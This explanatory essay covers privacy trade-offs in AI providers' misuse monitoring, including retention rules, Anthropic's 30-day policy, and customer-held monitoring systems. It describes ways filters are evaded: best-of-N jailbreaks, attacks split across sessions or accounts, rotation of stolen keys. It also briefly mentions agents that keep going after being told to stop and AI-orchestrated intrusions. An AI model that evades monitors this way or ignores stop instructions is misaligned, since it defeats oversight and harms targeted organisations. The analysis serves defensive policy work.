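# The Privacy Cost of Misuse Monitoring and Whether It Drives Users to Unmonitored AI Models

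## What misuse monitoring records, and where a user who objects can go

Misuse monitoring means checking prompts, outputs and accounts on an AI service for signs of harmful use, whether by software or by people. Companies that sell access to large language models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use it to catch activity such as malware writing and automated influence campaigns. It also reduces privacy for users who are doing nothing wrong, because the company may keep their text and sometimes read it. Critics add that monitoring partly undermines its own purpose, because a user who dislikes it can switch to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). If they run it on their own hardware, no AI company sees the traffic. The strength of these criticisms depends on what providers record and where users who object go.

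### The life of a request

A prompt to a hosted model travels encrypted, but the machine running the model ordinarily has to decrypt it to process it. The provider's systems (or those of a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, if the customer buys access there) therefore hold the full prompt from the start, including any source code or passwords the user pasted into it. The later steps affect how long somebody keeps the prompt and who can read it.

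The first step is a filter, and only software handles the text at this stage. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, models that each score the conversation for one type of violation as it runs. If a score is high, the company can add hidden instructions that steer the answer, or stop the answer altogether. A refusal occurs when a model or its filter declines, blocks or reroutes a request. Refusals don't require a log, because a provider could block a prompt and delete it a second later.

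The next step is retention, which means keeping prompts and outputs for a period after the model answers. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days for all use of its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Anthropic also deletes API text within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. A court can demand stored text, staff with the right permissions can open it, and an intruder who breaks into the servers can copy it.

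Storage also lets the provider examine many requests together. For suspected cyber misuse, Anthropic uses software to summarize each interaction and then search the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This step arguably reveals the most about the user, since a series of summaries describes a project rather than a single question.

If the software flags something, a person may read it. Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that, for its strongest models, no employee can read retained conversations by default, only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and every access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets authorised employees read flagged prompts only from secured workstations and only after a team manager approves the request. Some of Anthropic's customers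 can get audit logs showing who opened their data, but everyone else has to trust the published description.

Ordinary text is deleted after 30 days, but Anthropic can keep text that its classifiers flagged as a violation for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same periods for consumer plans. OpenAI keeps logs longer where the law requires it, or where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm.

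Business customers can negotiate much of this away. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed the request, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that staff cannot review the content. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps classifier results and, according to its *API and data retention*, may hold flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer on particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Individuals mostly cannot get ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version does not cover ChatGPT's free or paid consumer plans. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' retention on its strongest models, which it calls covered models,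 even for customers who had ZDR.

### What a single request cannot show

The filter still runs under ZDR, so the case for storing text has to rest on misuse that the filter misses. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The questions suggest an attack when read together, but security testers routinely ask each of them.

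A better filter does not fix this, because the text being scored does not contain the evidence that separates the attacker from the tester. A filter strict enough to block the attacker also blocks the tester. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts, so that each account's full history looks harmless. The same problem arises in the life sciences, where a legitimate-looking question can serve a dangerous larger project. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes life scientists who disguised the purpose of their requests.

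Anthropic's other example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the filter. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a filter misses 1% of such attempts, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the filter would catch about 297 of them, and a provider can notice that many high scores on one account without storing the prompts. Anthropic keeps those scores even under ZDR. Cases like Houze's, where nothing scored high, are a stronger reason to store text.

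In making this argument, neither company says how many attacks stored text revealed after a filter had missed them. The argument still holds, but it requires only some memory across requests, which someone other than the AI company could hold. Both companies are building systems that can leave the logs in the customer's own storage. In OpenAI's system, OpenAI receives only a safety signal, a short alert giving the type or severity of the suspected misuse.

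### Why security work is sensitive to logging

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. IT Brew's *How GenAI has impacted the role of the pen tester* (2025) notes that a log of this work can contain live credentials and attack tactics. Aaron Herndon, a tester at the security firm Rapid7, told the outlet that the firm allows no customer details to reach a cloud-hosted model, and that he had used in-house models run locally for help with reports. The interview dates from June 2025, a year before Anthropic's retention rule, so some testers were already using local models without a new logging policy having driven them to it.

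Many penetration testers use hosted AI services. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey by CREST, an industry body, of 62 security providers in 19 countries. Of these, 69% used AI in penetration testing, mostly for tasks such as drafting reports and analysing data, with general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Gemini. Those reports describe clients' security weaknesses, so the firms have either found the services' terms acceptable or not examined them closely. Of the firms surveyed, 85% expected clients to ask about their AI use. According to Packetlabs' summary, CREST's optional standard calls for testers to show that they control client data that passes through AI, including the jurisdiction where it is held.

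Confidential source code raises the same worry. *Why Zero Data Retention Should Be Non-Negotiable When Your Team Uses LLMs*, from the security firm Xint, argues that storing logs for 30 days gives an intruder 30 days to reach them, whereas without storage the intruder has to intercept requests live, which is much harder. Xint has a commercial interest because it advertises its own zero-data-retention agreements, but its point about time is right.

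Unpublished vulnerabilities are even more sensitive. People who find a flaw in widely used software usually keep it secret, or "under embargo", until a fix is ready. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a public security mailing list in April 2026, Stanley (2026) asked whether embargoes could survive hosted AI, since operators might train on the prompts and so reveal the flaw to other users. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that people should assume any use of a cloud model breaks an embargo, because the services would become prime targets for attackers, and that local models do not have this problem. Dahlman (2026) refuses to put client data on shared services but doubted the training risk, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes far longer.

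Dahlman seems to be right on that point, at least for business customers, since OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. The risk of theft remains. Bachmeyer was more concerned about a third risk, that a model which finds a bug for a defender will also find it for an attacker, and deleting logs does not prevent that. In a follow-up, Stanley reported that many maintainers, whose work involves keeping secrets, had come to rely on AI so heavily that they resisted being told not to use it on embargoed flaws.

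A defender's prompts also look like an attacker's. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* observes that both sides regularly use the same basic tools, such as Wireshark and Metasploit, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. Under the retention terms above, text that a classifier flags as a violation may be kept for two years instead of 30 days, and a flag can lead to human review. An honest security researcher's text would be unusually damaging if it leaked, and it is probably more likely than most users' text to be kept and read.

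### Four reasons to leave

Displacement is when a user moves to another tool because of a rule on the first one. People leave AI services for at least four reasons, and only some of those are complaints about privacy, so the term is easy to misunderstand.

Some users object to being logged or identified. Identification usually means an identity check, also called KYC ("know your customer"), in which the provider verifies who a user or organisation is, often from a government document. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes businesses pushing back against Anthropic over logging because data retention made the best models hard to use with sensitive information. For European buyers, storage by the provider is also awkward to approve under the EU's data protection law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing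 to keep zero data retention*.

Other users leave because refusals block legitimate work, and Irregular warns AI companies that excessive strictness drives away valuable customers. Some find a cheaper alternative. Others lose legal access because of a government order or a company's list of permitted countries, and they may have had no complaint about the service.

A user's departure is a cost of monitoring only if that user would have stayed had the provider stopped logging, or dropped the identity check, and changed nothing else. This can be hard to determine in practice. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users models or settings with fewer restrictions on sensitive work, and Anthropic's requires identity verification, retention and, by default, human review of flagged content. A researcher who keeps getting refusals, reads those terms, decides not to apply and goes elsewhere has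 left over both refusals and logging. A survey that accepts only one reason for leaving will misclassify that researcher.

### Where leavers go

| Destination | Who can see the prompts | Who checks for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same company | That company | The same company, under the older terms |
| A rival's closed model | The rival | The rival |
| An open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, but not the model's developer | The host, if it chooses to |
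| A foreign company's own service | That company | That company, if it chooses to |
| Self-hosting (an open-weight model on hardware the user controls) | The user | Nobody |
| No AI at all | Nobody | There is nothing to check |

The easiest option for a user who objects is to switch to an older model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can keep using earlier Claude models on their existing terms, but those models are less capable and Anthropic's filter still runs. Switching to a rival may gain less privacy than the user hopes, since OpenAI also keeps logs for 30 days by default.

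Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) documents the wide use around the world of Chinese open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. "Switching to Chinese models" can refer to two nearly opposite choices. Someone who uses a Chinese company's own app or API sends every prompt to that company, which only changes who holds the text. Someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own machines sends nothing to China, because the computation happens locally. (Software around the model, such as a web-search tool, can still send text out, so a careful user cuts the network connection.) The hardware can be modest. Dahlman's example was a Qwen model on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, which Dahlman contrasted with Anthropic spending tens of thousands of dollars on a search for bugs. Keeping prompts private this way can mean using a much less capable model.

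### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the share of users leaving a monitored service who switch to AI models that nobody monitors for misuse. Multiplying this rate by the share of users who leave gives the share of all users who become unmonitored.

In a hypothetical example, a company imposes a logging rule on 1,000 security researchers, and 200 of them leave because of it. Of those, 120 switch to an older model from the same company, 50 go to a rival's closed model and 30 start self-hosting. The displacement rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The unmonitored share of the original group is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. It would be accurate to report either that a fifth of the researchers left or that 3% moved to unmonitored models.

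Real data will be harder to interpret. If 10 of the 30 self-hosters would have moved anyway to save money, the rule caused only 20 of the moves, or 2% of the original group. Users of third-party hosts count as unmonitored only if the host does no checking, which an outsider may not know. Some testers keep using a hosted model for routine work but run client data through a local one, a shift that would show up only if requests were counted instead of people.

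The number of users who leave is also a poor measure of risk. Attackers have the most reason to avoid monitoring, so the 3% who leave could account for far more than 3% of the misuse. Or the 30 could all be honest testers with strict client contracts, in which case the company has lost some customers but no attackers.

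## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with extra filters on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those filters lifted and was open only to approved partners. For both, Anthropic introduced a requirement that every prompt and output be stored for 30 days, wherever the customer bought access. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated, and those businesses could not opt out.

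The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored text from its consumer plans and from businesses on its ordinary API terms. But organisations with ZDR, whether they dealt with Anthropic directly or went through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, now had to turn on retention to use the new models. According to Anthropic's help page on the policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a customer could turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. A law firm, for example, could have used Fable 5 on its own software and an older Claude model on client files.

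### How the terms changed after June

Anthropic has since rewritten that help page.

| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read stored text | After a flag for potential serious harm, or when the customer asks in writing | Only through a controlled route, for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' software | Blocks copying, export and download | No mention |
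| What Anthropic may keep beyond 30 days | Text in a safety investigation, or text the law requires it to keep | Text its automated systems have flagged, or text the law requires it to keep |
| Text from Amazon's Bedrock service | Stays in the customer's AWS environment | Stays in AWS |

Most of these edits give Anthropic more discretion. The June page listed two situations in which an employee could read a conversation. The current version gives an automated flag only as an example of when review can happen, which doesn't rule out other occasions. Reviewers may well still use software that blocks copying, but Anthropic no longer promises this on the page. The page still includes the access log and the option for eligible customers to manage their own encryption keys.

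The exception to deletion matters most. A safety investigation presumably begins when a person decides to open one, whereas a classifier can flag text just by giving it a high score, which can happen with ordinary security work. The edit probably came before the September concessions, because it already appears in a version of the page that mentions no model later than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's separate list of covered models still describes the exception as a safety investigation and gives 30 days as a minimum. A customer who reads both pages can't tell what happens to text that a classifier flagged and nobody investigated. Anthropic may have only described the same practice better the second time, since its general terms already allowed it to keep flagged text for up to two years.

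### Whether the text left Amazon's cloud

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers models from several developers through its Amazon Bedrock service. Part of Bedrock's appeal was that those developers never saw customers' prompts. Anthropic promised on its June help page that text retained from Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. On launch day AWS told customers the opposite, warning that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's technical documentation, *Data retention*, also said that AWS would share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. A cautious customer had reason to believe AWS, since it ran the service.

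AWS has since changed the arrangement. Under the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS still stores text from Bedrock customers without an exemption for up to 30 days, but keeps it inside its own boundary. Amazon staff may review the text, and Anthropic does not receive it. If a customer lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores the text in whichever region processed the request, which matters for European buyers.

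The way AWS introduced the setting created a risk that developers would turn on retention without their security teams noticing. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, without advance notice to security teams. AWS also recorded changes to it under a different label from other Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring tools could miss them. Administrators could block the setting across an organisation, but AWS put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation that it didn't announce.

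### Anthropic's case for storing the text

Anthropic's main argument, about attacks spread over many requests, doesn't obviously justify storing data from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Those customers are typically established businesses with negotiated contracts, and a spy or an extortionist is unlikely to apply for such a contract.

Stolen credentials are a better reason for retention. An API key identifies the paying customer to the provider, so anyone who steals one can use the model as that customer, with ZDR if the customer has it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, considers this the more grounded half of the case. By its account, Anthropic had seen attacks in which someone used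 a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, staff or clients, and had caught several of them only by examining multiple requests together.

Forrester mentions that retention is also meant to reduce false alarms in the filters. Without the text of refused requests, it's hard for a provider to work out which refusals were mistaken and correct an overcautious filter. Users who object to both logging and refusals may therefore be asking for things that at least partly conflict.

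### What the threat reports add

The help page cites a state-sponsored espionage campaign as an example of misuse that storage helps reveal. According to Anthropic's report on the campaign, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 targets in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

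Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, which Anthropic labels GTG-10007, targeted roughly 50 organisations. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They took student records from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

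The group's methods fit Anthropic's argument fairly well. A lead AI agent divided the reconnaissance among many subagents running in parallel. Other workflows searched security products and network appliances for unknown flaws, and one turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a single month. A subagent that decompiles firmware is doing the same work as an honest researcher. The evidence of an attack lay in the combination of that work with target lists and stolen passwords, which the group saved from one session to the next. But those saved files also weaken the argument a little, because an agent that reloads them exposes the victims and their passwords to the filter together. Some single sessions may therefore have revealed the attack without any stored history.

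The same report includes several cases of stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Attacks this long give some support for keeping data for weeks, because a provider that deleted everything after a day could only ever examine a fragment of the activity. The hacktivist also rotated between keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners, which makes it harder to rely on spotting unusual traffic volumes instead of storing text.

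However, all but one of the misuse cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the new rule doesn't apply. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic therefore caught nearly all of these operations under its older terms. These cases are evidence that monitoring works, and probably that stored text helps, but they don't show what Anthropic gained from the June rule, which extended storage to customers with ZDR. The cases involving stolen keys could show this if the keys' owners had ZDR, but Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters thefts doesn't make clear whether they did.

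The apparent absence of cyberattacks using Fable and Mythos is also hard to interpret. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, but attackers may also have avoided models they knew were logged, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks. Fable 5 was available for only part of the period.

In its accounts of these operations, Anthropic doesn't report how many the per-request filter caught in time versus how many came to light only when software compared stored requests. The closest thing to a count appears to be the "several" attacks that rud.is cites from the risk report, but without a total, we can't tell whether that is most of them or very few.

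In the same risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention. Axios quotes its warning of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". A company has little reason to accept that risk for a rule it considers useless, so the warning is decent evidence that Anthropic believed its own argument, though not that the rule catches attackers. OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow, and within about a week it previewed a system meant to preserve zero data retention on its most advanced models.

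### What storage costs the customer

The retention rule creates problems for customers even if no reviewer ever opens their text. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and that their own staff already had the necessary training and clearance. Anthropic's reviewers lack both, however carefully the company logs their access. Health data raises a similar problem. In the United States, a company that handles patient records for a hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user whose organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS, but had none that covered sending the data to Anthropic.

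When AWS was sharing text with Anthropic, Anthropic became a "sub-processor" under European law, meaning a supplier's supplier that handles personal data. According to InfoQ, regulated customers then had to amend their data-processing contracts, update their lists of sub-processors, revise their records, and review the legal basis for each use of the model. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects personal data rather than trade secrets, and it allows a supplier to store personal data if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too strong as a general statement. Still, some companies' lawyers will refuse to accept the rule, and one German commenter quoted by InfoQ called it a deal breaker.

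Companies outside Europe face similar work. Anthropic's customers explained that when they add a trusted data vendor, they have to notify all their clients, update their contracts with them, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. A business may decide that a somewhat better model isn't worth months of this work.

Storing conversations also gives an intruder more to steal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The incident exposed models, not customers' stored conversations, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects those.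 But it does show that vendors' contractors got past Anthropic's controls and that the company didn't notice on its own.

Finally, a government or court can demand whatever a company has stored. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. AWS is also American, so European customers of Bedrock had already accepted that exposure for anything AWS kept, but under zero data retention (ZDR) there were no stored prompts to hand over.

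A court order can override a company's promise to delete data, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without ZDR. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and it did not affect API customers with ZDR because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

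In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, and to keep preserving data from accounts the news publishers had flagged. For more than four months, its usual 30-day deletion had not applied to a very large number of people with no connection to the lawsuit.

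Anthropic's rule has the same exception for text that the law requires the company to keep. An API customer that gave up ZDR to use Fable 5 would no longer be exempt from an order like the one against OpenAI.

### Who held off, and what they used instead

Microsoft reacted first. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, citing Reuters and The Verge, reported on 10 June that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the retention terms. The block applied to the model menu in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. According to The Free Press Journal, other Claude models stayed on that menu because they ran under zero data retention (ZDR). TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft directed staff to its own alternatives,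 though partners' models were still available. The known substitutes were Microsoft's products and older Claude models, and none of these reports describes employees moving to open-weight models on their own hardware.

Microsoft's decision is an unusually clear case of an objection to logging, because the company kept using other models from the same developer and the stated difference was retention, not refusals or price. Microsoft also sells competing AI products, which may have made the decision easier. The case was only a brief test of behaviour. JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026) records that a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone on 12 June, and that the retention rule was still in force when access returned on 1 July.

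In June, The Information reported that customers other than Microsoft were also holding off, even though many firms were willing to pay top prices for the model's coding ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. It could not use another model instead, because it wanted to measure Fable 5 itself.

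*Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware, 14 September), based on reporting by The Information, describes how companies including Nvidia and Palantir limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. Their main fear was that AI companies would train on their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on such customers' data by default, and Anthropic had ruled out training on text kept under the rule, so part of this fear concerns something the providers say they don't do. Customers also complained that they couldn't tell what metadata the providers collected, which seems a fair complaint.

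It is unknown which models Nvidia's and Palantir's employees used instead. Tom's Hardware mentions that air-gapped servers, which have no outside connection, have become vital to some large AI users. This suggests some self-hosting, but it doesn't show how much there is or whether the June rule caused it.

Willing writes that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic says it consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, as well as a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. This is good evidence that banks wanted different terms, but it is also unknown where the work they kept off Fable 5 went. Many may have stayed with the models they already had. A bank that used Claude Opus under ZDR in May and was still using it in August had passed up a better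 model while remaining an Anthropic customer.

### The change of 1 September

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement system that can keep the monitoring logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the replacement entered public beta on 24 November.

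The exemption covers only the Fable models, now including Fable 5.2, and only a customer's own internal business applications. The headline on Willing's article, which said Anthropic was dropping the requirement for "Mythos and Fable 5.1", was therefore too broad. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. For customers who buy through Amazon, the launch terms reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* made ZDR available until 31 December 2026. Customers can apply for the new controls using the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but applying does not guarantee access.

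The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about stolen keys. Big enterprises are attractive targets for key theft, and the June rule had extended storage to their traffic. Anthropic then let eligible companies use its strongest public model for months without storing their prompts. Perhaps it judged that its filters were good enough for a short period with known customers, or perhaps it was losing too much business. Its announcement includes no estimate of the added risk.

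As of December 2026, 30-day retention is still the default for every Fable and Mythos model. An organisation that had ZDR must accept storage to use them unless it has an exemption. The exemption doesn't cover Mythos, so the approved partners who use it must accept storage too. The rule also applies to companies that build products on Claude for outside customers, unless they have agreed separate terms with Anthropic. Individual subscribers and businesses that never had ZDR keep the retention terms they had before June.

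## Monitoring with the logs in the customer's own storage

Anthropic's 30-day rule combined three jobs: keeping the text, scanning it with software, and having a person check what the software flagged. One company doesn't have to do all three. OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system in which the customer can keep the text while software still searches it for misuse. The systems differ mainly in who gets the alert.

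Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that someone still has to store some data. The customer now keeps the text, so the "zero" in zero data retention (ZDR) now refers only to what the AI company keeps. Anthropic now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR", and in its documentation for the new one, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic.

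### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The existing filter first scores each prompt by itself. For ZDR customers, the text then stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software examines related requests together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past the filter or an attack presented as routine research. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that continue after the user has told them to stop, which is a fault in the model rather than misuse by a person.

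If the software finds something, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity, such as "intrusion, high" (an invented label), and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own storage. If it thinks OpenAI made a mistake, it can appeal and choose which evidence to send.

Holding the encryption keys gives the customer only limited protection. OpenAI already sells a service in which it generates a key to encrypt the customer's content, and the customer's own cloud account manages a master key. In the usual version of this design, the master key encrypts the first key, so the customer can cut off access by withdrawing the master key. But monitoring software has to decrypt text to search it, so while it runs, the customer has to trust that it does only what OpenAI has described. OpenAI hasn't said whether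 Private Safety Processing uses this key service.

Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure. Tetali's conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems. Updates pose a challenge because a new version could send OpenAI more than the old one did. Protected hardware can help customers check which version is running, but OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention using it here.

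OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It doesn't appear to have done either by early December. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, named Microsoft and Databricks as early testers, so some version of the system exists. It also pointed out that until the white paper appeared, nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's central claim that the software finds patterns across requests without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

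### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement for the June rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), has been in public beta since November. The company designed it after consulting more than 100 corporate customers.

Under EFS, prompts and outputs go into the customer's own storage account at a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Software analyses a rolling window of this traffic, so the oldest conversations drop out as new ones arrive. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of a stolen key. When it detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security staff then investigate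 the alert, which they can fetch from storage or through an API and feed into the software they already use to collect security warnings.

The privacy protections are three separate options: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys, and fully automated review, which removes Anthropic's staff from the process. A company that turns on only customer-owned storage may still have Anthropic's staff involved in review. The keys have the same limitation as OpenAI's, since the customer creates the key and then gives Anthropic access to it, as described in Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*.

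The arrangement is somewhat different for customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages. The cloud company runs the safeguards, and the text stays within its environment. This is a big change for Google's customers, because in August Google's documentation allowed authorised Google employees to assess flagged prompts from Fable and Mythos, and customers couldn't encrypt those logs with their own keys.

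It's less clear what Bedrock customers can use today. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the supported services, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still describes customer-owned storage and customer-managed keys as planned. If those options aren't ready when eligible customers' temporary ZDR ends on 31 December, Amazon will store the logs even for a bank that wanted to keep them in its own storage.

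| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers (still in development in August) | Customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses that option |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's |
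| What the alert contains | Full alert for the customer, category and severity for OpenAI | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who receives it | Both | Customer |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI, using the signal | Customer can cancel its own keys. Anthropic hasn't described suspending an account over a Safety Case |
| How to appeal | Customer chooses what evidence to send | No special procedure announced |

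### What Anthropic still learns

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that flags go "directly to the customer" and that its own employees don't need to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the stronger claim that nobody at Anthropic reads the signal. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's retention documentation mentions the company receiving even the number or categories of Safety Cases. Its software produces the alerts on its own platform, so it could presumably collect this information if its contracts allowed it.

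Anthropic probably still learns something from the older filter, which scores each request, because EFS adds a second layer of monitoring on top of it. Anthropic already kept those scores under ordinary ZDR agreements, and there is no obvious reason for it to have stopped. If it still keeps them, it could suspend an EFS customer over a high-scoring request but not know about a slower attack that only the Safety Case describes.

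The clause that lets Anthropic keep flagged text for up to two years, even under ZDR, is more troubling. It doesn't mention EFS, but Anthropic calls the new option "EFS ZDR" on the same page, so on a plain reading the clause applies to it too. That would contradict the promise that only the customer keeps the text. Anthropic may have written the clause for the older arrangements and not updated it. Until it does, a careful customer would want its contract to specify whether the clause applies to EFS.

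If Anthropic learns nothing from Safety Cases, it will know less about attackers. The company's threat reports depend on its staff investigating what the software finds. When a customer's security team closes a case by itself, Anthropic won't learn the attacker's methods, or be able to warn others about them, unless the customer chooses to share them.

### One stolen key, ten sessions

Suppose an employee of an insurance company accidentally publishes an API key, and an attacker uses it to break into the company. The attacker spreads the work over ten sessions in two weeks. In the early sessions, the attacker asks the model which of the company's servers face the internet and what software they run. In later ones, the attacker has the model write a script to test logins and asks what the company's security tools record. In the last, the attacker uses the model to sort a stolen customer database.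 The company's engineers make similar requests in an ordinary month, so the filter lets every session through.

Under Legacy ZDR, the evidence disappears after each answer. Under either new system, the insurer's storage keeps a record of every session. Suppose the software recognises the pattern after the seventh session, on a Friday evening.

With Private Safety Processing, both the insurer and OpenAI get an alert. OpenAI sees a severe intrusion warning on a known insurer's account, but can't tell whether someone stole a key, an employee turned dishonest, or the insurer hired penetration testers. Suspending the account would stop the attacker before session eight, along with every claims tool and coding assistant that runs on that account. Blocking a single key would do less damage, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the signal identifies one. To get access back quickly, the insurer may have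 to show OpenAI some of the text it had wanted to keep private.

With EFS, the Safety Case goes to the insurer. Someone on duty can trace the activity to one key and cancel it within minutes without interrupting anyone else's work. If nobody looks until Monday, the attacker has the whole weekend to finish. The filter is still running, but it has already let the first seven sessions through.

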